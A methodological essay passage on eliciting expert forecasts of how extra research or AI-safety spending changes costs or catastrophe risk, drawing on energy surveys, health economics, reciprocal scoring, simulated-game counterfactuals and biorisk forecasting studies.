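| Best case (10th percentile) | 38% | 4% |
| Median | 34% | 6% |
| Worst case (90th percentile) | 30% | 6% |

Returns clearly diminished with each increase in budget. In interviews, experts said that a larger programme might run short of trained scientists, and that laboratory research could not solve some problems, such as congested power grids.

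It is much less clear how quickly returns diminished per dollar, because surveys defined "middle" and "high" budgets differently. In Bosetti's survey, the middle budget was one and a half times the current one and the high budget was twice the current one, so the step from current to middle added as much money as the step from middle to high. If the median results in the table applied to those budgets, the first step would achieve nearly six times as much per dollar as the second. In a survey by researchers at Harvard, the middle budget was whatever the expert recommended and the high budget was ten times that. For an expert who recommended tripling current spending, the same results would mean that the first step achieved 77 times as much per dollar as the second.

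Anadón and colleagues also tested for diminishing returns in the surveys that specified dollar amounts, and reported that they found no support for them. But they used logarithmic scales for both cost and spending, so they were testing whether each 1% increase in spending lowers cost by a smaller percentage as budgets grow. Their estimate that a 1% larger budget lowers cost by 0.26% already implies diminishing returns in dollars. Under that estimate, each doubling of the budget cuts the effect of the next dollar by 58%.

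Experts who answered in person gave median costs 50 to 70% lower than those who answered online, a bigger difference than the 40% drop from the low to the high budget. The analysts couldn't fully separate the effect of the interview from other differences between the surveys, because the in-person surveys were also the ones that appeared in journals. A shift in level like this also changes the absolute size of a gain, since a 20% saving is worth twice as many cents if all of an expert's cost estimates are twice as high.

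The differences between groups of experts partly reversed from solar to nuclear power. European and private-sector experts tended to be more optimistic about solar, although this result depended on which surveys the analysis included. American and academic experts tended to be more optimistic about nuclear. Anadón and colleagues suggest that experts are influenced by their own recent experience. Solar companies had watched prices fall, while nuclear companies had dealt with delays and rising costs. An analyst therefore can't apply a correction for expert bias in one technology to another, let alone to AI risk.

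Nemet and colleagues combined 16 surveys of 169 experts, covering nuclear power, solar power, two kinds of bioenergy and carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from power-station emissions. Larger budgets lowered the best-case cost of every technology except carbon capture, for which the analysis found no significant effect. There were only 18 observations of carbon capture, too few to tell a small effect from none. Experts were also less certain about its cost than about any other technology's.

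Across all five technologies, experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than experts who didn't, mostly because they could imagine better outcomes. The pooled nuclear analysis had found that in-person ranges were narrower, but only 3% of its observations came from interviews. Experts are usually overconfident, so Nemet and colleagues see the wider ranges as a reason to pay for interviews. They also found that higher budgets generally didn't make experts more certain. For solar power, higher budgets made experts less certain, perhaps because more money would let researchers try riskier ideas.

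### From three medians to two block effects

Suppose an expert gives the following forecasts for the cost of a unit of solar electricity in 2030. The numbers are invented, but each range is as wide relative to its median as the average range in the solar surveys.

| Annual research budget | Median cost | 10th to 90th percentile | Fall in median from previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (current) | 10 cents | 6.5–15.4 cents | – |
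| $200 million | 8 cents | 5.2–12.3 cents | 2 cents |
| $300 million | 7 cents | 4.5–10.8 cents | 1 cent |

The block effects are 2 cents for the first extra $100 million and 1 cent for the second. To estimate the marginal effect at the current budget, an analyst has to assume a shape for the curve between the answers. If the curve is a parabola and d₁ and d₂ are the effects of two equal steps, the slope at the start is (3d₁ − d₂)/2 per step, which here is 2.5 cents per $100 million. The answers can't be used to estimate the average effect of the first $100 million of the budget, because nobody asked the experts what would happen with no budget.

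It is less obvious how confident the expert is that the first step would do more than the second. The ranges overlap almost completely. If costs at the three budgets varied independently, the second step would turn out to save more than the first about 40% of the time. (This assumes that the distributions are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.)

But the costs at different budgets wouldn't vary independently. If silicon turns out to be expensive, it will be expensive whatever the research budget. In the extreme case, all the uncertainty comes from factors that change the cost by the same percentage at every budget, and the first step always saves exactly twice as much as the second. With a correlation of 0.9 between the logarithms of the costs, the second step would still save more than the first a little under a third of the time. So the same three distributions are compatible with either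 near certainty about diminishing returns or hardly any confidence in them.

Researchers can find out which is closer to the truth by asking about the difference directly. For example, they could ask the expert, "Suppose the cost turned out to be 13 cents at the current budget. What would it have been with $100 million more?" If the answer is still 8 cents, the expert is treating the two costs as unrelated. If it is 10.4 cents, the expert expects the same proportional saving whatever the cost.

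Subtracting medians is also only an approximation, because the difference between two medians is not generally the median of the difference. Means can be subtracted exactly, even when the outcomes are correlated. An expert's probability of catastrophe already averages over everything the expert is unsure about, so researchers surveying experts about AI risk can subtract probabilities without this problem. They would still need to ask separately how sure each expert is of the difference.

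### Comparison with actual costs

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared how well experts and simple models based on past trends forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some models used Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to how much of it people have built so far, and others used a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily over time.

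The models' ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it. Nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and models, underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the energy sector caused by government policies and market forces. In its summary of the research, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the Italian climate institute CMCC adds that governments relying on such forecasts may be overestimating the cost of limiting climate change.

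This tests experts' cost predictions only at the budgets governments actually chose, so it doesn't directly test what they said about other budgets. Suppose an expert predicted a cost of 10 cents at the current budget and 8 cents at double the budget, and the cost at the current budget turned out to be 5 cents. Doubling the budget might still have saved 2 cents, as the expert predicted. If research would have lowered the cost by the predicted 20%, it would have saved only 1 cent. If factories had already made the improvements that researchers would have discovered, it might have saved nothing.

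The models can't settle this either, because neither law includes the research budget. A government could use Wright's law to predict the price of solar panels quite well and still not know how another $100 million of research would change it. The models' success is therefore a reason to distrust the cost levels and ranges that experts predict, but it doesn't give a better estimate of the marginal effect.

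Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past forecasts have often found experts seriously overconfident, so they propose a hybrid form of elicitation. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, in which experts rated how complex a technology's components are and how much they need customising for each site, which experts can judge more easily than cost. The researchers then used past data on similar technologies to estimate how fast costs would fall as production grew. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

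That is encouraging, though wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones. The method also requires a record of how past technologies with particular characteristics turned out. Experts could rate how hard an AI safety problem is or how easily researchers could divide it up, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes, averted or otherwise, with which to convert those ratings into an estimate of risk reduction.

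### What a small change in the English health budget buys

Health economists can measure more of the effect of spending. England's National Health Service has a fixed budget, so paying for a new drug means giving up some other treatment. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated the loss of health to patients that results. They compared local health authorities that spent different amounts on cancer, heart disease and other conditions, and estimated how death rates changed with spending.

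The central estimate was that the service gains or loses one quality-adjusted life year (QALY, a year of life in full health or a longer period in worse health) for every £12,936 added to or cut from its budget. At that rate, funding a drug that costs £25,000 per QALY takes nearly twice as much health from other patients as the drug provides. At the time, the body that decides which treatments the service should offer generally accepted drugs at £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

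This is an estimate of a marginal effect because it comes from differences in spending around the existing budget. But much of the health the service provides doesn't show up in death rates. To convert deaths into quality-adjusted life years, the researchers had to make assumptions about how long people live after treatment saves them, and how much treatment improves patients' quality of life as well as extending their lives. Researchers at York later asked experts about assumptions like these in a formal elicitation.

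The experts in that exercise filled gaps in a calculation that otherwise relied on data, so they didn't have to estimate the value of the whole health budget. Experts on AI safety could likewise estimate only the link from research output to risk, but they would have a far larger gap to fill, because the York researchers had data on deaths, the outcome they cared about most.

Grigore, Peters and colleagues had found little research on whether any elicitation method is more useful than another, so for *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (2016) they invited 27 clinical experts to estimate the same quantities by two methods.

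### Combining the experts

An analyst with several experts' answers has to decide what to do when they disagree. Researchers often use one of three established procedures:

- In the Sheffield protocol, experts make private judgements and then discuss them with a facilitator. The group finally agrees on a single distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
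- Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, has experts answer additional questions to which the analyst knows the answers. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow on those questions get more weight in a combined distribution, and nobody has to agree with anyone else.
- In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates in private. The analyst then averages the revised answers, usually with equal weights.

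All three protocols are ways to get good answers to whatever question the analyst chooses, but none was designed to separate marginal from average effects. If the analyst asks about the benefit of AI safety funding "per dollar", experts can answer with an average under any of these protocols, and a discussion might persuade everyone to make the same mistake.

Medians and averages can both be used to combine expert estimates at several budget levels, but the analyst should calculate each expert's expected reduction in risk before combining the answers. Suppose three experts put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 50% with current spending, and at 1%, 9.5% and 30% with double the spending. The median risk falls by half a percentage point, from 10% to 9.5%. The experts' individual reductions are 1, 0.5 and 20 points, so the median reduction is 1 point. Comparing the median risks gives a figure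 half as large because it uses only the reduction expected by the expert whose risk estimates are in the middle. With simple averages, the order makes no difference, but the result depends mostly on the expert who expects a 20-point reduction.

### Questions for a survey on AI risk

A survey on AI risk could follow the energy surveys quite closely. It would need to go through these steps in order:

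1. Define the catastrophe and the date. Unlike the survey by Saeri and colleagues, also specify a budget, starting with what current spending is and what it includes.
2. Describe the additional money: who provides it, when it arrives, and whether AI companies carry on with their existing plans. In the solar surveys, assumptions about how many panels people would install had a strong effect on the forecasts. Assumptions about how fast companies develop AI could matter just as much.
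3. Ask what the next sum of money would pay for, before asking for any numbers. An expert who can't name anything may be about to guess.
4. Ask for the probability of catastrophe at current spending, then after two equal increases, and then after a cut. The steps have to be large enough for experts to give different answers. Someone who thinks in whole percentage points can't report a change of one basis point.
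5. Show experts the reductions that their answers imply, and let them change the answers. Suppose an expert says 10% at $2 billion a year, 9.6% at $3 billion and 9.4% at $4 billion. The two increases remove 40 and 20 basis points, so one year's extra spending costs $25 million per basis point for the first increase and $50 million for the second. With the parabola from the solar example, the price at current spending is $20 million. An expert who finds these prices absurd should reconsider the probabilities.
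6. Ask how likely each increase is to achieve nothing or to raise the risk, and how likely the second is to achieve more than the first.
7. Let experts read each other's reasons and revise their answers privately, then subtract each person's answers before combining them.

The researchers should also ask some experts about increases of $500 million instead of $1 billion. If both groups estimate the same reductions, the experts are probably responding to the words "more" and "much more", and dividing their estimates by the dollar amounts would be meaningless.

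## Tests of whether effect estimates are calibrated

A survey of this kind would give funders numbers for how much each increase in spending lowers AI risk, and they would want to know how often such numbers are right. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% and a grant lowers it by one basis point, to 4.99%. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting that fall, at the usual 5% significance level, needs

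n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.0499 × 0.9501) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 74.5 million

worlds with the grant and as many without it. For a grant that averts a single microdoom, each group would need about 750 billion worlds. Detecting a change in the slope takes more worlds than detecting an effect of the same size. If one grant removed a basis point and a second grant of equal size removed half a basis point, the experimenter would need about 900 million worlds at each of three budgets to show that returns had diminished.

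Researchers have instead tested forecasters on observable outcomes. Many of these tests check only a level, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic. Some check a block effect, by comparing an outcome with and without an intervention. To check a slope, researchers need outcomes at several amounts of the same input, which they rarely have.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Forecasters often estimate how likely one event is if another happens. For example, they might estimate the risk of catastrophe if safety spending doubles and the risk if it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates may not be the effect of the money, since funders may double their spending because AI has become more dangerous.

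In an invented example, the world is equally likely to turn out reassuring or alarming, and funders are more likely to spend extra money if it is alarming.

| World | Chance that funders spend the money | Risk without the money | Risk with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 20% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Alarming | 80% | 15% | 14% |

The money lowers the risk in both worlds, by an average of 0.75 percentage points. Yet the correct conditional forecasts are 11.7% if funders spend the money and 5.4% if they don't, because funders are more likely to spend it in the alarming world. Someone who subtracted one forecast from the other would conclude that the money adds 6.3 percentage points of risk. If the governments that fund safety work are also the ones that regulate AI carefully, the difference will instead make the money look more effective than it is.

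Both forecasts in the example are perfectly calibrated, so even a long record of accurate conditional forecasts would not show that a forecaster can estimate effects. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the standard notation to distinguish conditional probabilities from the effects of interventions. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when X happens by itself, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody intervenes to make X happen.

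Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same problem with mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. They propose asking what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged, so that the forecaster has no reason to consider what led to the decision. A survey on AI safety could similarly specify a donor who gives $1 billion tomorrow for reasons unrelated to any news about AI.

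The estimated effect also depends on the baseline. Karger and colleagues note that an ordinary forecast already includes some chance that the policy will happen anyway. Suppose there is a 40% chance that other funders will soon provide the same $1 billion, whatever the level of risk, and that a second $1 billion would add nothing. The difference between the ordinary forecast and one that assumes an immediate gift is then only 60% of the gift's full effect, measured against a world where nobody provides the money. A donor deciding whether to give may want this smaller figure, because it allows for what others would have done. An analyst drawing the response curve needs the full effect, and therefore needs a third forecast that assumes nobody provides the money.

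### Predicting effort at different rates of pay

In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested experts on something close to a response curve. They recruited 9,861 people online to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with one point for each pair of presses. They paid everyone a flat fee of $1 and randomly assigned people to 18 treatments, with different bonuses and other encouragement. They then showed 208 academic experts the results for bonuses of 0, 1 and 10 cents per 100 points, and asked them to predict the average score in each of the other 15 treatments.

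Two of those 15 also varied only the rate of pay, so the experiment gives five points on one curve. The last column is calculated from the average scores.

| Bonus per 100 points | Average score | Shown to the experts? | Extra points per extra cent, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | Yes | – |
| 0.1 cents | 1,883 | No | 3,620 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 | Yes | 162 |
| 4 cents | 2,132 | No | 34 |
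| 10 cents | 2,175 | Yes | 7 |

The experts disagreed least about the 4-cent bonus and most about the 0.1-cent one, which workers received as 1 cent per 1,000 points. On average, they expected this tiny bonus to raise the score by less than 160 points, but it raised the score by 362. About 35% of them thought such low pay would discourage people, making them work less than they would for no bonus. Some earlier experiments had found this effect, but it didn't appear here.

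A simple formula did much better. DellaVigna and Pope fitted a curve for the cost of effort to the three visible results, and it predicted 1,893 points for the tiny bonus and 2,116 for 4 cents. A second formula gave similar predictions. A straight line between the results for 0 and 1 cent would have predicted only 1,572 points for the tiny bonus, which is less accurate than the experts' average forecast.

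This test comes closer than the others to checking a slope, and the experts did worst where the curve was steepest. They had also seen real results for amounts above and below those they were asked about, while nobody has any such results for AI risk.

The other treatments show that a forecast can be accurate about a level but poor about an effect. In one of them, workers received an unexpected gift of 40 cents, regardless of their score. The experts predicted 1,709 points and the workers scored 1,602, an error of 7%. But workers with no bonus had scored 1,521, so the gift added 81 points, and the experts had expected it to add 188, which is 2.3 times as many.

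The experts ranked the six treatments with no personal reward for a higher score in exactly the right order. Predictions that DellaVigna and Pope derived from published experiments had more than twice the average error of the experts' forecasts. Experts might likewise rank AI safety projects better than they estimate how much each one reduces risk, but the experts in this experiment specialized in motivation and knew of many similar experiments.

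### Counterfactuals in simulated worlds

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used simulations in a programme called FOCUS because they let researchers run the same history twice. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that people who review a failure often conclude that they would have avoided it if, for instance, they had double-checked their assumptions. That conclusion is a counterfactual forecast, and normally nobody can find out whether it is correct.

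IARPA had hundreds of people make counterfactual forecasts about complex simulations, working out how events would have differed if someone had acted differently on a particular date. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who study forecasting, entered a team that included "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers said that people normally make counterfactual forecasts by intuition and that the aim was to help them learn from history.

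The design tests counterfactual judgement because the simulation supplies the correct answers. IARPA says that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary includes no scores. Karger and colleagues say that superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated in IARPA's tournaments, on questions that included patterns of outcomes in simulated social systems. Calibration on those patterns concerns levels. The counterfactual questions concern block effects, the total effect of changing one action, which can't show the slope, the effect of each additional unit.

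Lee and colleagues have since published results for AI models. They use Freeciv, a computer game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts its state at later turns, up to turn 270. Lee and colleagues can also copy the saved game, change something and let the altered version play out. In one trial they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold.

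All nine models in these trials made better forecasts of the altered game, on average, when Lee and colleagues told them about the change. Their average Brier scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These improvements are small. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

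In a further, less encouraging check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on ordinary forecasts (lower is better) and 0.165 when the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the average gains, because learning about a change can improve a forecast and still leave it poor. Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations and warn that skill in the game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents.

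The gold trial resembles a very large grant. In Lee and colleagues' sample game, the richest civilisation had 455 gold at turn 60, so another 500 would have more than doubled any treasury. They also scored each forecast only against the altered game, so a model that predicts games well in general could score well without understanding what the gold did. To test a block effect, meaning the effect of the whole 500 gold, they could score the predicted difference between the two versions of the game. They could test the slope, meaning the effect per extra unit of gold, by adding 50, 100 and 200 gold to copies of the same game.

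Chance affects each game, so a single pair of games gives a poor estimate of the true difference. Lee and colleagues suggest playing the same starting position many times with different random events, and comparing forecasts with how often each outcome occurs. The calculation at the start of this section then applies to the game, but with much easier numbers. If an amount of gold raised a civilisation's chance of survival from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 games with the gold and 1,600 without it would be enough to detect the effect.

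### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward careful forecasts when nobody will ever learn the answer. Karger and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work out the best answer it can, they should do the same.

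Forecasters can also agree without doing much work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They would win the same prize whether they all answered zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The lazy answers are ruled out if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the serious work. Karger and colleagues therefore recruit people with strong records.

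Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group was promised prizes for accuracy and another for matching the predictions of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery.

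| Basis for prizes | Median accuracy, best guesses | Median accuracy, full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Lottery | 0.34 | 0.32 |

These figures show by how many standard deviations the median participant beat the lottery group's average. (The lottery group's own median is positive because a few very bad forecasts dragged down its average.) For best guesses, rewarding participants for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy, though it worked slightly but significantly worse for full ranges. The superforecasters did better on best guesses than any of these groups, with a median of 0.87. The study tested only forecasts of levels, not estimates of effects.

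A second study used the method to estimate the effects of policies. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks predicting US deaths from Covid-19, first without any new policy and then under each of eleven policies and two bundles. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year.

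Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right, since they had access to the same research and the prizes rewarded agreement. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths without new policies. The actual number was just under 379,000, so the forecast was off by more than the effect they expected from any of the policies. Their effect estimates could still have been reasonable, for example if each policy would have prevented the proportion of deaths they expected.

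The forecasts can be partly checked against later research. Karger and colleagues cite studies which also found that contact tracing and restrictions on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was considerably stricter than many of the rules and recommendations the United States adopted.

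The forecasters estimated block effects, starting from the policies and habits already in place. A federal ban on large gatherings, for instance, might have done little because many places had already banned them. The forecasters also expected the bundle to prevent fewer deaths than the combined total for its parts if each were introduced separately. They thought a mask mandate by itself would prevent about 30,000 deaths and the stay-at-home order even more. Once one was in place, the other would therefore have added much less than it would have achieved alone.

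Two of the policies had a price, $20 billion for a vaccine prize and $100 billion for testing. The forecasters ranked the prize last for preventing deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may not have thought a lack of money was holding back the leading vaccines. Karger and colleagues asked about only one amount for each policy, so even these answers don't show how the forecasters expected the effect to change with spending.

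*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes comparing ways of reducing existential risk with reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another team's estimates. When forecasters estimate marginal effects, this method could reward the common mistake of giving the average effect instead. Suppose that past safety spending has averted an average of 70 microdooms per $1 million, and that the next $1 million would avert 40. A forecaster who correctly works out 40 but expects the other team to answer 70 can expect to score better by also answering 70.

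Karger and colleagues' main safeguard against missing information is a large team. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This works for facts because they are easy to pass on, but someone who notices a mistake in reasoning still has to convince most of the team before its median changes. After the 2020 study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

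### Forecasts about AI

One study has compared forecasts of AI's effect with the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the language models available in mid-2025. The trial measured how many completed all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

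| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst. That is true of their forecasts of the success rates with and without language models, but the virologists were closer on the relative effect of the models. The virologists' medians imply that the models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that the models would double it. The actual rate was slightly lower with the models. These are differences between medians in small groups, so the order could easily change with other participants.

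The trial was also too small to measure the effect precisely. Its success rates imply that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, and a rough 95% interval for the effect runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. This interval excludes the 15 points implied by the full sample's medians, but only narrowly excludes the superforecasters' 8 points. The trial tests a block effect, the difference between having access to the models and not having it, so it doesn't show whether people can predict the effect of slightly better models or slightly more access. Analysts could use trials like this one as test questions in Cooke's method.

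An earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

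Adding two safeguards to that scenario lowered the median to 0.4%: AI companies would prevent users from getting around their models' restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. The fall of 85 basis points is the combined effect of both measures, and nobody estimated their costs, so a funder can't use it to work out what $1 million towards either would achieve.

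Most participants in the same study thought that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the non-profit group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. These forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test, while those in the later study overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Raising the later estimate to correct for the earlier underestimate would therefore have made it less accurate.

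METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a smaller pilot survey about AI that automates AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The medians were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Assuming that AI outperforms people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

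These conditional forecasts show that the superforecasters would treat success on month-long projects as important evidence, and that such success would resolve most of their disagreement with the experts. They don't estimate what would happen if a funder paid for AI to reach that level. The survey also can't yet test calibration on the questions that run to 2029. METR calls the results suggestive because the sample was small and participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

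The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or a halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed much faster AI progress, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. If safety work also changed both groups' estimates by similar proportions, their estimates of a programme's effect in basis points would differ by a factor of at least 36.

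### Very small probabilities and interventions of different sizes

Even a forecast of the risk itself is hard to check when the probability is very small. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Ordinary scoring hardly distinguishes between these answers. If the true chance is 0.3%, someone who answers 1% gets a Brier score that is, on average, only 0.00005 worse than that of someone who answers 0.3%. Researchers would need about 1,200 separate questions with that same true chance to show that answers of 1% are too high, and they would expect only three or four of the events to happen.

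The 15 forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial's results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. This slightly supports the 0.3% estimate, but predicting what novices can do in a laboratory is only one part of predicting an outbreak.

Simulated worlds can produce many rare events, but the evidence from them so far is discouraging. Lee and colleagues report that when models forecast a civilisation's treasury 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half the outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile, so the models underestimated how often things would go badly wrong. It isn't known whether human experts make the same mistake about AI, and an error in 10% estimates doesn't translate directly into an error in 0.3% estimates.

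An experiment by DellaVigna and Pope gives a reason not to assume that experts' small estimates are always too high, even though many psychologists think that people give small probabilities too much weight. Some workers were offered a 1% chance of $1 per 100 points, which is worth 1 cent on average. Half the experts thought that this would motivate people more than a certain cent, but it produced 1,896 points, compared with 2,029 for the certain cent. However, the weight people give a probability when they decide how hard to work may not match the probabilities they report.

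Another worry, familiar from the energy surveys, is that people give much the same answer however large the intervention is.

Forecasters did respond to size in the biological studies. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine repeating it with newer models.

| Imagined success rate with language models | Median outbreak risk | Rise in risk per extra point of success |
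|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | – |
| 25% | 0.7% | 2.0 basis points |
| 50% | 1.3% | 2.4 basis points |

The answers increase nearly in a straight line. Unlike most surveys, this one asked about enough levels to produce two slopes, but nobody can check them, and they describe how forecasters would interpret a trial result rather than the effect of an intervention. The pandemic forecasters also distinguished between sizes, ranking a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people as the second least effective policy but a ban on gatherings of more than 10 as one of the most effective.

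In the key-pressing experiment, the experts seem to have overestimated how much the size of a donation matters. Some workers earned money for the Red Cross instead of themselves, at either 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. The experts predicted that the higher rate would add about 80 points, but it added only 11. Random variation could account for much of the gap, because the standard error for each treatment was up to 30 points. Experts who know that one intervention is ten times as large as another may thus overestimate or underestimate the difference in their effects.

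In all three cases, the same people answered questions about each size, so they could see what had changed and may have felt their answers should change too. Other results are less encouraging. When Parry and colleagues told 65 of the forecasters that the language models had produced no detectable benefit, 30 didn't change their estimate of outbreak risk, even though most of the original group had expected a benefit. Some may have thought the trial irrelevant to outbreaks in 2028, while others may not have distinguished between probabilities as close as 0.3% and 0.2%.

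A survey on AI risk could ask different experts about different sums, which would show whether their answers change with the size of a grant. But testing whether the answers change by the right amount would require a setting, such as a simulated game, where researchers can run the same scenario with each sum and count the outcomes.
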